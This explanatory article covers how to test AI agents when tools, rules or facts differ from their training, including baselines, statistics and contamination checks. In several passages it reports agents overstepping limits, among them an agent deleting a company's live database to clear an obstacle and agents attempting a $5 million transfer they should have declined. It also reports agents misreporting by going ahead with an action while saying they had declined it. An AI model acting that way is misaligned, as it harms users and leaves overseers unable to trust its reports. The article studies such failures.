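# Testing AI agents on changed tools, altered rules and facts newer than their training data

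## What an agent expects and what it finds

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It reads a task, issues a command or calls a tool, and uses the result to choose its next action, until it finishes or gives up. An agent can open a spreadsheet, change the figures and email the file to a colleague, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it. Agents write software, search the web and handle customer complaints, relying on many expectations learned in training, such as that a folder will accept new files or that the first entry in a list is numbered zero. These expectations are usually right. Researchers increasingly study what agents do when they are wrong, because the world has changed since the model was trained, a tester has altered the tools or rules, or the environment is unlike anything the model has encountered before.

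### Model, harness and prior

A language model by itself only produces text. Another program, called the harness, has to give it the task, carry out the commands it writes, return the results and decide what to keep in the model's context as the work gets long. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* includes memory of past interactions in its definition. This matters here because the model can't learn from an error message ten steps back if the harness has dropped it. A score therefore always reflects both the model and the harness, and Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the two working together.

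A model's prior is what training has led it to expect before it observes its current environment. The prior is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in most agents these stay fixed while the agent works. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe a model in use as a fixed function from the text in front of it to the probabilities of the next word. Each new observation lengthens the text but doesn't change the function. They conclude that current agents vary what they try without improving any underlying model of their surroundings, though they leave open whether computation over a growing text could partly serve the same purpose.

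A model's prior persists after an observation contradicts it. The contrary evidence has to outweigh the prior again at every step, and it can do so only if it is in the model's context or in notes that the harness has kept. The system in *EvoBelief* (2026) therefore leaves the model unchanged and keeps two records outside it. The first describes the present situation, and the system wipes it at the end of each episode. The second describes how this particular environment responds to actions, and the system carries it over to later episodes and corrects it as evidence comes in.

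### Why the subject matters for safety

An agent with no prior knowledge would have to learn by trial and error, and some of its errors would do damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, devotes a section to this problem. Common exploration methods pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and make no attempt to avoid disastrous ones. This might lose a few points in an Atari game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. The paper gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. A language model gets this kind of prior knowledge from the text it was trained on. *SENSEI* (2025), a method that uses a pretrained model's judgments of what is interesting to guide a learning agent, is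 based partly on the same hope that prior knowledge can make exploration safer, although it claims only that such exploration is potentially safer.

The 2016 agenda also describes a cleaning robot that was trained on factory floors and then works in an office. It might use harsh chemicals there, or try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it encounters one. The robot performs badly and, worse, doesn't know it. The agenda therefore proposes that a system in an unfamiliar setting should often perform well and should know when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

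A case from April 2026 shows the same pattern in software. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine job for a company named PocketOS, in its staging environment (a copy of the system for trying things out). According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran into an obstacle and "fixed" it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting firm Railway, which took nine seconds and erased the company's live database. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that when PocketOS's chief executive asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation. An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, and the story comes from a customer in dispute with both suppliers. But the guess,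 as described, was a natural default because many companies keep staging separate from their live systems, and the agent could have checked it with a minute's reading.

Reading the documentation would have been a probe, an action taken to learn how the environment works rather than to complete the task. Probes can be dangerous, as in the helicopter example, but many involve almost no effort or risk. An agent that is confident in its prior beliefs is less likely to try either kind.

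*Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains why a wrong assumption does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot that assumes wrongly gives the user bad information, which the user may still catch. An agent's mistake may be impossible to reverse, and later steps build on it. The agent also usually leaves no record that it was guessing, so nobody knows where to step in.

### Three kinds of mismatch

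The most familiar mismatch arises because the world changes after a model is trained. Developers collect a model's training text up to a date called the training cutoff, and the data contains little or nothing from after it. Anthropic lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's knowledge can become less reliable even before the cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025 but says the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. This is presumably because people keep writing about a month long after it ends.

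Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried out Google's Gemini 3 just before its release in 2025. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. It would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. It apologised after it got access to live information.

A mismatch can also be deliberate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that is about to chop an onion when the knife is not in its usual place. Testers make this kind of change on purpose and call it a perturbation. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) perturb tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. They take a task that an agent has already completed and find something the successful run relied on, such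 as permission to write files in a folder named /workspace. They then make the folder read-only without telling the agent. The instructions and the standard of success stay the same, and the task remains solvable.

Another reason to alter a task, or to write new ones from recent events, is that an old test may measure memory. This can happen through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the solutions, web crawlers copy a benchmark's own files, and some developers deliberately train on test items to climb a leaderboard. Filtering out exact copies doesn't remove all contamination, since a paraphrase can preserve the structure of the problem. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted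 benchmarks can leak into training indirectly, through collected datasets or the outputs of other models. On a contaminated test, the agent's prior fits the task too well, so the agent may be recalling an answer it seems to be working out.

Some tests put agents in environments with no familiar counterpart, where they can act and observe but cannot look anything up. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, the agent starts without knowing what its actions do, what the rules are or even what the goal is (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026). The agent's prior is little help in predicting how such a world works. It may still supply good habits of investigation, but it may also lead the agent to mistake the game for one it already knows.

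These mismatches need different remedies. If the world has changed since the cutoff, somebody has usually written the change down, and an agent with a search tool can find it. No document mentions a folder that a tester has made read-only, so the agent has to learn about it from the machine. In the unlabelled game, it must work everything out from its own moves. In practice, the mismatches can be hard to distinguish. For example, an agent cannot easily tell whether a software update renamed a tool last month or a researcher renamed it that morning.

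### From noticing to acting

An agent whose expectation is wrong must notice the mismatch, gather evidence about it, revise its belief, and act on the revised belief. For example, an agent tries to save a file in the read-only folder and gets an error. It notices the mismatch if it attributes the error to the folder rather than to a mistake in its command. It then has to check the folder's permissions for evidence, give up the belief that it can write there, and either restore write access or find another way to complete the task.

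Each step can fail separately. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents break down on long jobs, includes an agent that goes on writing database queries after someone has renamed the columns, because it never looks at the current layout again. Some of those queries fail, which at least gives the agent something to notice. Others run and return wrong answers. (The stale belief in that case came from a snapshot of the database and not from training, but the agent has the same four things to do.)

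*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to gather evidence "premature exploitation". An agent in an unfamiliar environment commits to actions based on its training before it has found out what the tools do or what constraints apply. The researchers blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks but not for gathering information.

What an agent does after noticing a change matters at least as much as noticing it. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues had a judge built on GPT-5.5 label each turn of agents' runs on 140 altered command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change almost equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.5, since it did the judging and the researchers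 kept only tasks it had solved at least once. Scripts, not the judge, marked the final results, and Grok-4.20 was far behind on these too, although it also trailed on the unaltered tasks. Even so, the labels suggest that the models differed mainly in what they did after noticing the change.

Rewarding the last step is awkward because an obstacle may be deliberate. An agent that restores write access to the folder has adapted by the test's standard, but in a company somebody may have made the folder read-only for a reason. A full diagnosis would include that reason. The PocketOS agent was also getting round an obstacle. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by breaking operational constraints, and they want tests to examine conduct as well as results.

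### How much evidence should change a belief

An agent can stick to its prior after seeing contrary evidence without being stubborn, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an agent is using a new tool that returns entries from a list by number. Many programming languages count from zero, so the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that this list does too. It asks for entry 1 and gets the entry at the top, as it would if the list counted from one. This is not conclusive, because somebody may have just deleted the old top entry, but suppose the result is 20 times likelier if the list counts from one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence. The odds fall from 99:1 to 99:20, so the probability that the list counts from zero is 99/119, or about 83%, and counting from zero is still the likelier explanation.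 A second independent observation of the same strength brings the odds to 99:400 and the probability to about 20%. A third brings the probability close to 1%.

So an agent that keeps its belief after one surprise may be reasoning well, because its prior protects it from flukes. If it had started at even odds, the same observation would have left it 95% sure that the list is numbered from one, even if the real cause was a deleted entry.

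However, an agent can be right to keep a belief and still not be sure enough to act on it. The chance that it had the numbering wrong was 1% before the surprise and is now 17%. If the next step is to read another entry, the agent can carry on, and it will learn something either way. If the next step is to delete entry 1 permanently, it has a 17% chance of destroying the wrong record, and checking again would take one more request. The agent fails if it doesn't check, or if it checks and doesn't update its belief. An agent that never checks again stays 83% confident in its numbering. Another may check five times, explain away every result and stay 99% confident. Both delete the wrong record, and a tester who sees only the deletion can't tell which mistake the agent made.

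A tester also cannot say exactly when persistence becomes unreasonable without knowing how strong the prior was. An agent that started at odds of 9,999 to 1 should still lean slightly towards zero after three contrary observations, with a belief of about 56%, but a fourth should reduce that belief to about 6%. Making the prior a hundred times stronger adds at most two observations before the belief should flip.

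The multiplication also assumes that each observation is independent evidence. Sending the same request twice to a list with the same missing entry provides no new evidence, so a careful agent would ask for entry 0 instead. Independence also makes Gemini 3's argument with Karpathy look a little less absurd. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model dismissed his repeated attempts at proof and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. If all the evidence comes from one person who may be lying, ten pieces of it are hardly stronger than one. The model changed its answer after a web search gave it evidence from another source.

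## Comparisons that separate learning from recall

A success rate alone can't show whether an agent adapted to altered rules. An agent that still completes 55% of its tasks after the change may have worked out the new rules, but it may also have guessed well, or carried on as before and succeeded wherever the change hardly mattered. Amayuelas and colleagues warn that improvement due to a model's prior can be mistaken for learning.

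An average score over repeated attempts doesn't separate learning from recall either. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play 20 text games with odd hidden rules, five or ten times each. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, running in the same harness, had almost the same average score, 51.1 and 50.2 on a common scale. But Qwen 3.8 Max gained 25.2 points between its early and late attempts and Kimi K3 gained 17.1, so Kimi K3 evidently started higher and learned less.

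To find out how much of a score comes from learning, testers have to run the same agent under other conditions and compare the scores.

### The original against an altered version

The simplest comparison is between an agent's success rate on a familiar task and its success rate on an altered version. The drop gives a first estimate of how much the agent relied on prior knowledge. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison on 11 tasks, using language models rather than agents. The models had to add numbers in base 9 as well as base 10, for example, and write programs for a version of Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models did substantially worse on the altered versions.

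The prompts stated the altered rules, but the models might still have misread them. Wu and colleagues checked for this with much simpler questions, such as which number follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the full tasks.

A drop in score is easiest to interpret if only one thing has changed. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a program generates variants of office tasks in which the request, the deciding facts and the correct decision stay the same. One set of variants differs only in how many tool schemas the agent sees. A tool schema is the machine-readable description of a tool's name, inputs and purpose. The variants with longer workflows change more than length, because they also require the agent to list three sources in its answer instead of one.

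Testers also have to choose whether to report the drop in percentage points or as a share of the unaltered score. *AgentPerturb* (2026) pairs every unaltered run with perturbed ones and divides the loss by the model's unaltered score when it compares results across benchmarks. By that measure, an agent that falls from 80% to 60% and one that falls from 40% to 30% have both lost a quarter of their success, although the first fell by 20 points and the second by 10. A reader needs the unaltered score to convert one measure to the other.

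The larger problem is that the altered version may be harder. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has one more digit to reason about than base 10. They also asked models for the notes of well-known melodies in unusual keys. A model that recalls the tune in its usual key must then transpose it, and its errors may come from that extra step. However, needing the extra step may itself be a sign that the model relies on the familiar version.

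### New names and unchanged environments

Changing how an environment looks while keeping its rules the same shows how much an agent's performance drops merely because things look different. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) renamed tool parameters, reordered fields and changed date formats. Most of the 15 models they tested did about as well as before. Li and colleagues made a larger change in half of their games, replacing characters, objects or layouts between attempts while keeping the underlying rule. These changes could slow the agents' learning, and they tended to affect weaker models more. Some of what the agents had learned was presumably tied to the particular characters and places.

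Suppose new names alone lower an agent's score by 5 points, and new names with new rules lower it by 25. If the two effects simply add up, the new rules account for about 20 of those points. A tester who hadn't measured the effect of new names alone might attribute all 25 to the rules.

An agent may also use an action's name to recall what such an action normally does. The benchmark in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) includes versions in which actions keep their descriptions but have meaningless identifiers, although the paper doesn't report results for them. If an agent succeeded less often on those versions, that would suggest it had been relying on such recall.

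Testers also need to run agents in unchanged environments. One reason is that they often alter only tasks an agent has already solved, as Singh and colleagues did with their command-line tasks. This is reasonable, since an agent can't lose an ability it never had, but it can make scores fall even when the alteration has no effect. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task in a set, and the tester runs every task once and keeps the ones it solved. If the agent tries those tasks again unaltered, its score will fall from 100% to about 60%. The proper baseline is therefore a fresh run of the same tasks without the alteration.

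Unchanged environments also reveal false alarms. If every environment in a test has changed, an agent that always suspects a change will appear good at detecting change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied an automatic drift alarm, developed on GPT-4o-mini, to dialogues with two other models. With Llama-3 70B, the alarm went off in 11 of the 18 dialogues that contained a change, but also in 6 of the 12 that didn't. With Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 16 of 18 and 3 of 12. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real change by only about 1.2 in the Llama dialogues and by about 3.6 in the Gemma dialogues.

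In tests of rule drift, where the hidden rules change while the agent is working, a version without the drift also helps to distinguish agents that missed the change from agents that never learned the first rule. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes such a version.

### Taking away the feedback or giving away the rules

In a no-feedback condition, the agent gets the usual instructions and may think, but it sees no results from the environment. Whatever it achieves comes from its prior, its reasoning and luck. It should have as many turns to think as the exploring agent. Otherwise the exploring agent might do better because of the extra thinking rather than what it observed.

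In a told-the-rules condition, the tester gives the agent the true rules, so any remaining failures are failures to use them. If an agent scores 85% on the original tasks and only 60% on the altered ones after being told the rules, that 25-point drop can't come from failing to discover them. The altered tasks may be harder, or the agent's knowledge of the original rules may still interfere, as it seems to have done in the base-9 sums.

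The two conditions give a floor and a ceiling for the agent's score after exploring. The recovered share is the part of the distance between them that the agent covers:

recovered share = (explored − no feedback) / (told the rules − no feedback)

Suppose two agents both score 55% after exploring and 90% when given the rules. The first scores 20% without feedback, so it gained 35 of a possible 70 points by exploring, a recovered share of 50%. The second scores 50% without feedback, so it gained 5 of a possible 40 points, or 12.5%. The second agent was already good at these tasks and learned little from the environment.

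The second agent's lower recovered share doesn't prove that it explores worse. Both agents end up 35 points short of their ceiling, and the second one's prior knowledge may already have covered the easy rules, leaving only the hard ones to find. The recovered share is most useful for comparing agents that score about the same without feedback.

The measure becomes unstable if the floor and ceiling are close together. An agent that scores 80% without feedback, 85% after exploring and 90% with the rules has a recovered share of 50%. If chance moves the middle figure by 5 points either way, the share becomes 0% or 100%. The share can also be negative, which means the agent did worse after exploring than without feedback.

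An agent's score when it is given the rules may not be a ceiling on its performance. In one of the two artificial worlds in *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.1% in its best exploring run but only 69.5% when it received the rules without exploring. Systems without feedback scored between 0.5% and 11% there, so its recovered share is around 130%. Exploring apparently gave it practice in using the rules as well as knowledge of them. When it received the rules after exploring, it scored 91.9%. Using that score as the ceiling puts the share at about 95%.

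### What the harness keeps

Every score also depends on the harness, so a harness that discards earlier attempts can make a capable model look unable to learn. Li and colleagues tested this by changing what models could see of their earlier attempts at a game. When the harness discarded those attempts, Kimi K3's score rose by 0.3 points from early attempts to late ones. When the harness kept the complete record, the score rose by 16.9 points. Claude Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points without the record and rose by 11.4 with it.

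Agents often do worse with a summary of their history than with the full record. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one harness generalized from a failed combination and instructed Claude Opus 5 to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also reports that agents with the full history in context often outperformed agents with dedicated memory systems, and suggests that summaries lose details the agent needs later.

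The harness can have a large effect even on ordinary programming tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an experiment by Lewis that changed only how a harness managed a model's limited context. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks after the change, up from 43.

A tester who wants to compare models should therefore use the same harness throughout and report what information it retains between steps. In runs where the model is told the rules, those rules also have to stay in context throughout, or the measured ceiling will be too low. After a failure, the tester can check the logs to see whether the decisive observation was still in context when the model chose its action. If it wasn't, the failure is weak evidence about whether the model revises its beliefs.

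### How many tasks and how many runs

Chance can produce a drop as well. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of 200 original tasks and 50% of 200 altered ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is easy to work out for the difference if the two sets of tasks are independent:

√(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true drop could be anything from just above zero to nearly 20 points. Halving the standard error would take 800 tasks per version. Showing that one agent adapts better than another is harder still, because it requires comparing two drops, each with its own error. If both standard errors are 4.9 points, the standard error of the comparison is about 7, so an agent whose score drops by 10 points may not be more adaptable than one whose score drops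 by 20.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. Each altered task is a version of one of the same 200 originals, and the tester compares the agent's results on the two. Suppose the agent solves 90 tasks in both versions, 30 only in the original and 10 only in the altered version, and fails the other 70 in both. The success rates are still 60% and 50%, but 160 of the tasks had the same result in both versions, so the standard error falls to about 3.1 points. Pairing helps because some tasks are easier than others, and with separate sets of tasks, one version could get more of the easy ones by chance.

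*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates how much testers gain by comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Some of the noise comes from the choice of questions, and some from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the second kind, but Wang found that it was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons.

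Agent tests need repeated full runs because a small early difference can change the steps an agent takes later. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always pick its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A single success on an altered task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can reliably handle the change.

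Repeating a test matters more when the agent has to explore, because one discovery can affect every later answer. If an agent explores once and then answers 200 questions, those answers aren't 200 independent observations of its ability to explore. In *ExplorationBench*, repeated answers after the same exploration varied little, while scores from separate explorations by the same system differed by as much as 73.3 points.

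A few runs may not be enough to tell which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. When they compared pairings using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that establishing the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each. Three runs is a common choice, though these numbers come from one task with a finely graded score and won't carry over directly to other tests.

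Repeated runs also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with three runs on each of five tasks, which still gives only five paired observations. The apparent difference between the two systems was not statistically significant. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close positions on public rankings often don't support naming a winner.

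The recovered share is calculated from three scores, so it is affected by the sampling error in each. With 200 independent tasks in each condition, the first agent's share of 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. The second agent's share of 12.5% has a standard error of about 12 points, so that agent may have learned nothing.

### Counting harm separately

Two agents may have the same 55% success rate even if one asks the user what to do when the environment stops making sense, while the other guesses and deletes something that nobody can restore. The PocketOS deletion would have counted as a single failed task.

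*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in one detail, such as a conflict between two records, that makes it wrong to proceed. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score 0%, and choosing at random would score 25%.

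Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have and correctly held back on 65.4% of the others, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Which agent is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong action would do.

Agents also failed to decline properly in different ways. Across 17 models, they stopped without explaining why in 17.8% of the runs where they should have declined. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, though it does no direct damage. In 19.7% the agents went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In another 2.6% they went ahead and then said they had declined. For example, some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. This last failure is especially dangerous because the user may believe that nothing has happened.

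Counting only actual damage would miss some of the worst behaviour. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have declined, and it failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Testers should count the attempt as harmful, since another account might have had the funds. They can find such cases only by examining the whole run, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends, because most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

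Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the rate of violations by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of runs still gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits serious violations in 1%, so it is better to report the rate and the severity side by side.

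Measuring rare harms also takes far more runs than measuring ordinary failures. If an agent makes no irreversible mistakes in 200 independent runs, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that runs the agent 10,000 times a month would see about 150 irreversible mistakes each month.

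## Test items dated after the training cutoff

A temporal split divides test items into those dated before a model's training cutoff and those dated after it. Unlike most of the comparisons above, it doesn't require a tester to alter a task or withhold anything from the agent. A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its training data ended, so a much better score on the older items may mean that it saw some of their answers during training.

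### How a temporal split works

Testers first find the model's training cutoff, usually in the developer's documentation. They then date each item by when its answer became public, which can be long after the question did. For a forecasting question, they use the date the outcome became known. For a software bug, they use the date of the fix, since the bug report may be years older. For a research finding, they use the date of the first preprint, which often appears months before the conference paper.

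The testers then compare the model's scores on items dated before and after the cutoff, sometimes leaving a safety margin between the cutoff and the first items they count as new. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked models to forecast events that had already happened, and counted a question as new only if its outcome came at least 30 days after the cutoff.

Testers also have to keep adding items, because whether an item is new depends on the model. A programming task from January 2026 is new to Claude Opus 4.6 but may not be to Claude Fable 5, which has a later cutoff.

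Something a model read in training can improve its forecast even if the model doesn't remember the answer outright. Zhang and Stadie grade forecasts by the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, its error is 0.6², or 0.36. If what it read in training moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the error.

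Zhang and Stadie contaminated a model on purpose to check their methods. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. On questions with no planted documents, the two copies did equally well. On questions with 64 planted documents, the copy trained with the outcomes had an average error 0.063 lower than the other copy's. Its advantage was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth.

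### Drops without contamination, and contamination without drops

A model can score lower on questions dated after its training cutoff for reasons other than contamination. Zhang and Stadie gave five models only questions whose outcomes came after the models' cutoffs, so no answer could have leaked, and split each model's questions at the middle date. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check would have flagged all four for contamination.

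The researchers attribute the gap to recency. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts get worse further past the cutoff. When the researchers compared all five models on only the same few months of 2026, every gap became small and statistically insignificant.

A larger test wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a model's average error on the older questions is 0.15. Without leaked answers, the error might still have been 0.15, meaning leakage made no difference, or it might have been 0.40, meaning leakage lowered it by 0.25. The error can't exceed 1, so based on the scores alone, leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. The tester needs information from outside the test, such as a second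 model's scores.

Contamination can also be present when accuracy doesn't drop after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. On this task, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff. Three other models, given similar questions from an earlier set of papers, showed drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points.

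The way testers phrase a question affects whether they see a drop in scores after the training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming contest problems, had shown clear drops for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a model reword the problems while keeping the same solutions, the clear drops disappeared. On multiple-choice questions about news events, however, rewording only reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

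The same researchers also examined OLMo 2, a model with public training data, using 40 papers they knew it had trained on. They estimated which of about 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the newly written ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model may have trained on a paper and still get little help from it on a newly written question.

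If a model's scores don't drop on items dated after its training cutoff, the earlier items may have been in its training data without helping it, or may not have been there. Exposure that didn't help doesn't matter to someone checking whether a score is inflated. A drop is stronger evidence of contamination if the items copy public text word for word and scores fall abruptly at the model's own cutoff, since recency should lower scores gradually.

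### Correcting for difficulty

Newer items may simply be harder. Testers can estimate how much harder by using a second model that has had the same exposure to the older and newer items.

Suppose a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023 solves 60% of problems from 2023 and 45% of problems from 2024. Another model, with a 2025 cutoff, may have seen both sets and solves 62% and 58%. Its 4-point drop estimates how much harder the 2024 problems are. Subtracting that from the first model's 15-point drop leaves 11 points to attribute to exposure.

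Chance could account for much of that remainder. If each year has 200 problems and the four scores are independent, the 11-point remainder has a standard error of about 7 points. Running both models on the same problems should reduce the standard error.

The correction also assumes that both models would lose the same number of points to harder problems, or to events further from their cutoffs. A very weak model may do equally badly in both periods, so there is no drop in its score to subtract. Zhang and Stadie showed this with a Qwen3.5 model. They found no significant sign of contamination when they corrected its scores using GPT-5, which had a similar profile on clean questions, but the apparent inflation rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

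The method can locate contamination quite precisely if the comparison models are suitable. Zhang and Stadie used the original LiveCodeBench problems to compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models that had 2025 cutoffs. GPT-4o's relative success rate fell by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the five other dates tested. A general increase in difficulty is unlikely to explain these drops, because they occurred in a different month for each model.

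Many benchmarks have no suitable comparison model, because models with later cutoffs are usually more capable as well as more likely to have seen the test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found a stable effect only on a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. Testers can also measure each item's difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes counting how many models from before the benchmark's release can solve each item, and then comparing items of similar difficulty.

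### What the splits have found

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from 30 published studies of language models and asked them to design and run their own experiments. The score, called F1, combines how many of an agent's conclusions were correct with how many of the study's findings it recovered. The researchers rated each task's difficulty without looking at the agents' results. For two versions of an agent called OpenHands, they then compared tasks of the same difficulty level from studies dated before and after the model's training cutoff.

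| Model | Difficulty | F1 before cutoff (tasks) | F1 after cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 ± 1.9 (2) | 42.1 ± 21.4 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 ± 9.0 (5) | 33.6 ± 16.8 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 ± 4.6 (2) | 24.8 ± 8.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 ± 17.3 (6) | 61.6 ± 0.0 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 ± 15.1 (7) | 23.1 ± 23.8 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 ± 14.8 (5) | 31.0 ± 4.4 (5) |

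Scores were higher on tasks dated before the cutoff in three rows and on tasks dated after it in the other three. The largest difference, GPT-5's 21-point fall on medium tasks, is in the direction that contamination would produce. If the ranges are standard deviations across tasks, as the range of zero for a single task suggests, that fall is a little under two standard errors. One such result among six comparisons isn't surprising. But with one to eight tasks per cell, the test would also have missed a fairly large effect. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is no strong sign of contamination.

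Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, looked for a sudden drop in scores on 322 programming problems. In each problem, the model's program must query a judge program to get the information it needs. The researchers calculated each model's average score on all problems released in or after a given year, then repeated this for later starting years. The averages changed gradually for all six model configurations they examined, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

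This method can make a drop harder to see because the average includes many years at once. Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems it has seen and 50% of those it hasn't, and has seen the first five of six equally large years. As the earliest years are removed one at a time, the average slips from 66.7% to 60% over four steps, then falls to 50% at the last one. If the model's cutoff comes partway through the final year, even that last fall is smaller. The researchers also didn't align the years with each model's own cutoff, so their result is weak evidence against contamination.

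Other splits have been similarly inconclusive. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.744 on periods its training data might have covered and 0.728 on later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.053 to 0.085, includes zero, and the two sets of periods may also have differed in difficulty.

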